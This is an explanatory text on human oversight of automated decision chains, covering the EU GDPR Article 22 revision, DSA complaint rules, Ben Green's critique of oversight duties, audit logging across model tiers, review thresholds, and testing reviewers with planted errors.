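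The EU is revising the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, describes the Commission's proposal for Article 22 as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it.

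### Complaints about content moderation

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but it must give the user its reasons, including whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it solely by automated means. Smaller platforms are generally exempt.

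A chain of models could sort the complaints, find similar cases and draft replies, but it would not be allowed to reject the routine complaints and pass only the difficult ones to a person. The rule also covers successful complaints, whereas California's insurance law requires a clinician only for a denial.

This design saves a lot of work because few users complain. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 50,000 of them by mistake. If users contest 10% of the mistaken removals and 1% of the others, they file 14,500 complaints. At two minutes each, people would need about 480 hours to decide the complaints, compared with more than 33,000 to review every removal.

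Even if reviewers decided every complaint correctly, they would restore only 5,000 of the 50,000 posts. They would also reverse 34% of the decisions they reviewed, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The Act requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints, but, as with insurance appeals, the reversal rate does not show how often the machines make mistakes.

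The complaint system also covers some cases where a platform mistakenly leaves a harmful post up. A user who reported the post can complain about that decision, but if a model clears a harmful post and nobody reports it, there is no one to complain.

### Does a duty of human oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green argues that such duties can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, so an agency can adopt one and blame the human reviewer if it causes harm. The reviewer may then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

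Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. Before a chain of models could decide anyone's benefits, the agency would have to measure how often the chain's reviewers catch errors.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. Someone who has lost a benefit because of a wrong record needs a person who can listen, look at new evidence and override the model's decision. A second model may be given the same wrong record. Without a named person who has that power, the only remedy may be a lawsuit, which many people cannot afford.

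Green's criticism is strongest where reviewers face a long stream of mostly correct outputs. It is weaker for complaints, because the affected person has already identified the case and can explain what went wrong. But complaints also need an independent reviewer. In the Cigna case, a second company doctor upheld the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, and only an outside reviewer reversed it.

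### Tracing responsibility through the tiers

When a chain of automated and human decisions wrongly denies someone a loan, the mistake may lie with the first model, the engineer who set its threshold, the manager who staffed the review queue or the officer who signed the refusal. Without a record of each step, each of these people can blame the others or the model.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from the original data to the final action and its effects, with an entry for each handover between agents. For a loan, each entry could record the model's version, its verdict and confidence, the threshold applied, and the information the model received. If a person reviewed the case, the entry could also identify the reviewer and show which files they opened and for how long. Cleared cases need the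 same entries because no person has seen them, and the record may be the only way to reconstruct what happened.

Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs will have to record who verified each match.

Records are harder to assemble when the tiers belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, observes that an organisation loses control over the whole system once other organisations' agents take part. In the SCHUFA case, the lender could refuse the loan but probably could not explain the score. A bank that buys a tier from a supplier could avoid this with a contract that requires the supplier to give the reasons for each verdict.

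Someone also needs to be responsible for each threshold. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat choosing a threshold as both a technical decision and a decision about accountability, and want the justification recorded. In their example, a system checks a clinical answer against medical guidelines and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the answer goes to a reviewer. If a manager lowered the threshold to 0.70 to shorten the queue, the same answer would reach the doctor without review. The manager could be responsible for that case, but the reviewer could not, because they never received it.

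Reviewers also need a limit on their workload. Reid and colleagues examine failures in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. A person who spends five minutes on each file and reads for six hours a day can review 72 files a day. The limit works only if extra files wait or go to additional staff. If decisions on those files take effect automatically when the queue is full, the person who chose that rule should answer for them.

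A bank can then plant errors to find where a chain fails. Suppose it adds 100 fictitious applications that the models should flag. Tier 1 clears 5, tier 2 clears 9 of the remaining 95, and the officers approve 9 of the 86 that reach them. The chain stops 77, and each of the 23 misses can be traced to a specific tier and its owner.

The bank could also plant wrong recommendations to test whether its officers rely too heavily on the models. An officer who rejects 40 of 50 is clearly exercising judgment, and their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. An officer who signs 45 of the 50 is not exercising judgment, even if the models are rarely wrong in ordinary work. The results would help the bank defend the first officer's decisions under Article 22 and show that the second officer's signature may not count as a human decision.
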